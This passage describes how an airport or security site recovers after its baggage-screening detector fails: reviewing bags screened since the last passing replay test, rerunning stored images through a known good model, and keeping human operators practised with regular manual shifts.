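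Bags that went through before anyone noticed the problem also need to be reviewed. If the last replay test passed on Monday morning and the next one fails on Tuesday morning, the detector may have been unreliable for up to a day. If the site stored the images from that period, it can restore the known good version of the detector, run the images through it and alert the authorities to anything it finds. Otherwise, the site can only estimate how many items it missed.

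A recovery plan also depends on operators who can still screen bags without the model. An operator who has seen only bags with alarms for a year has had little practice with ordinary ones, so the site should schedule regular manual shifts and measure how many test items operators find.
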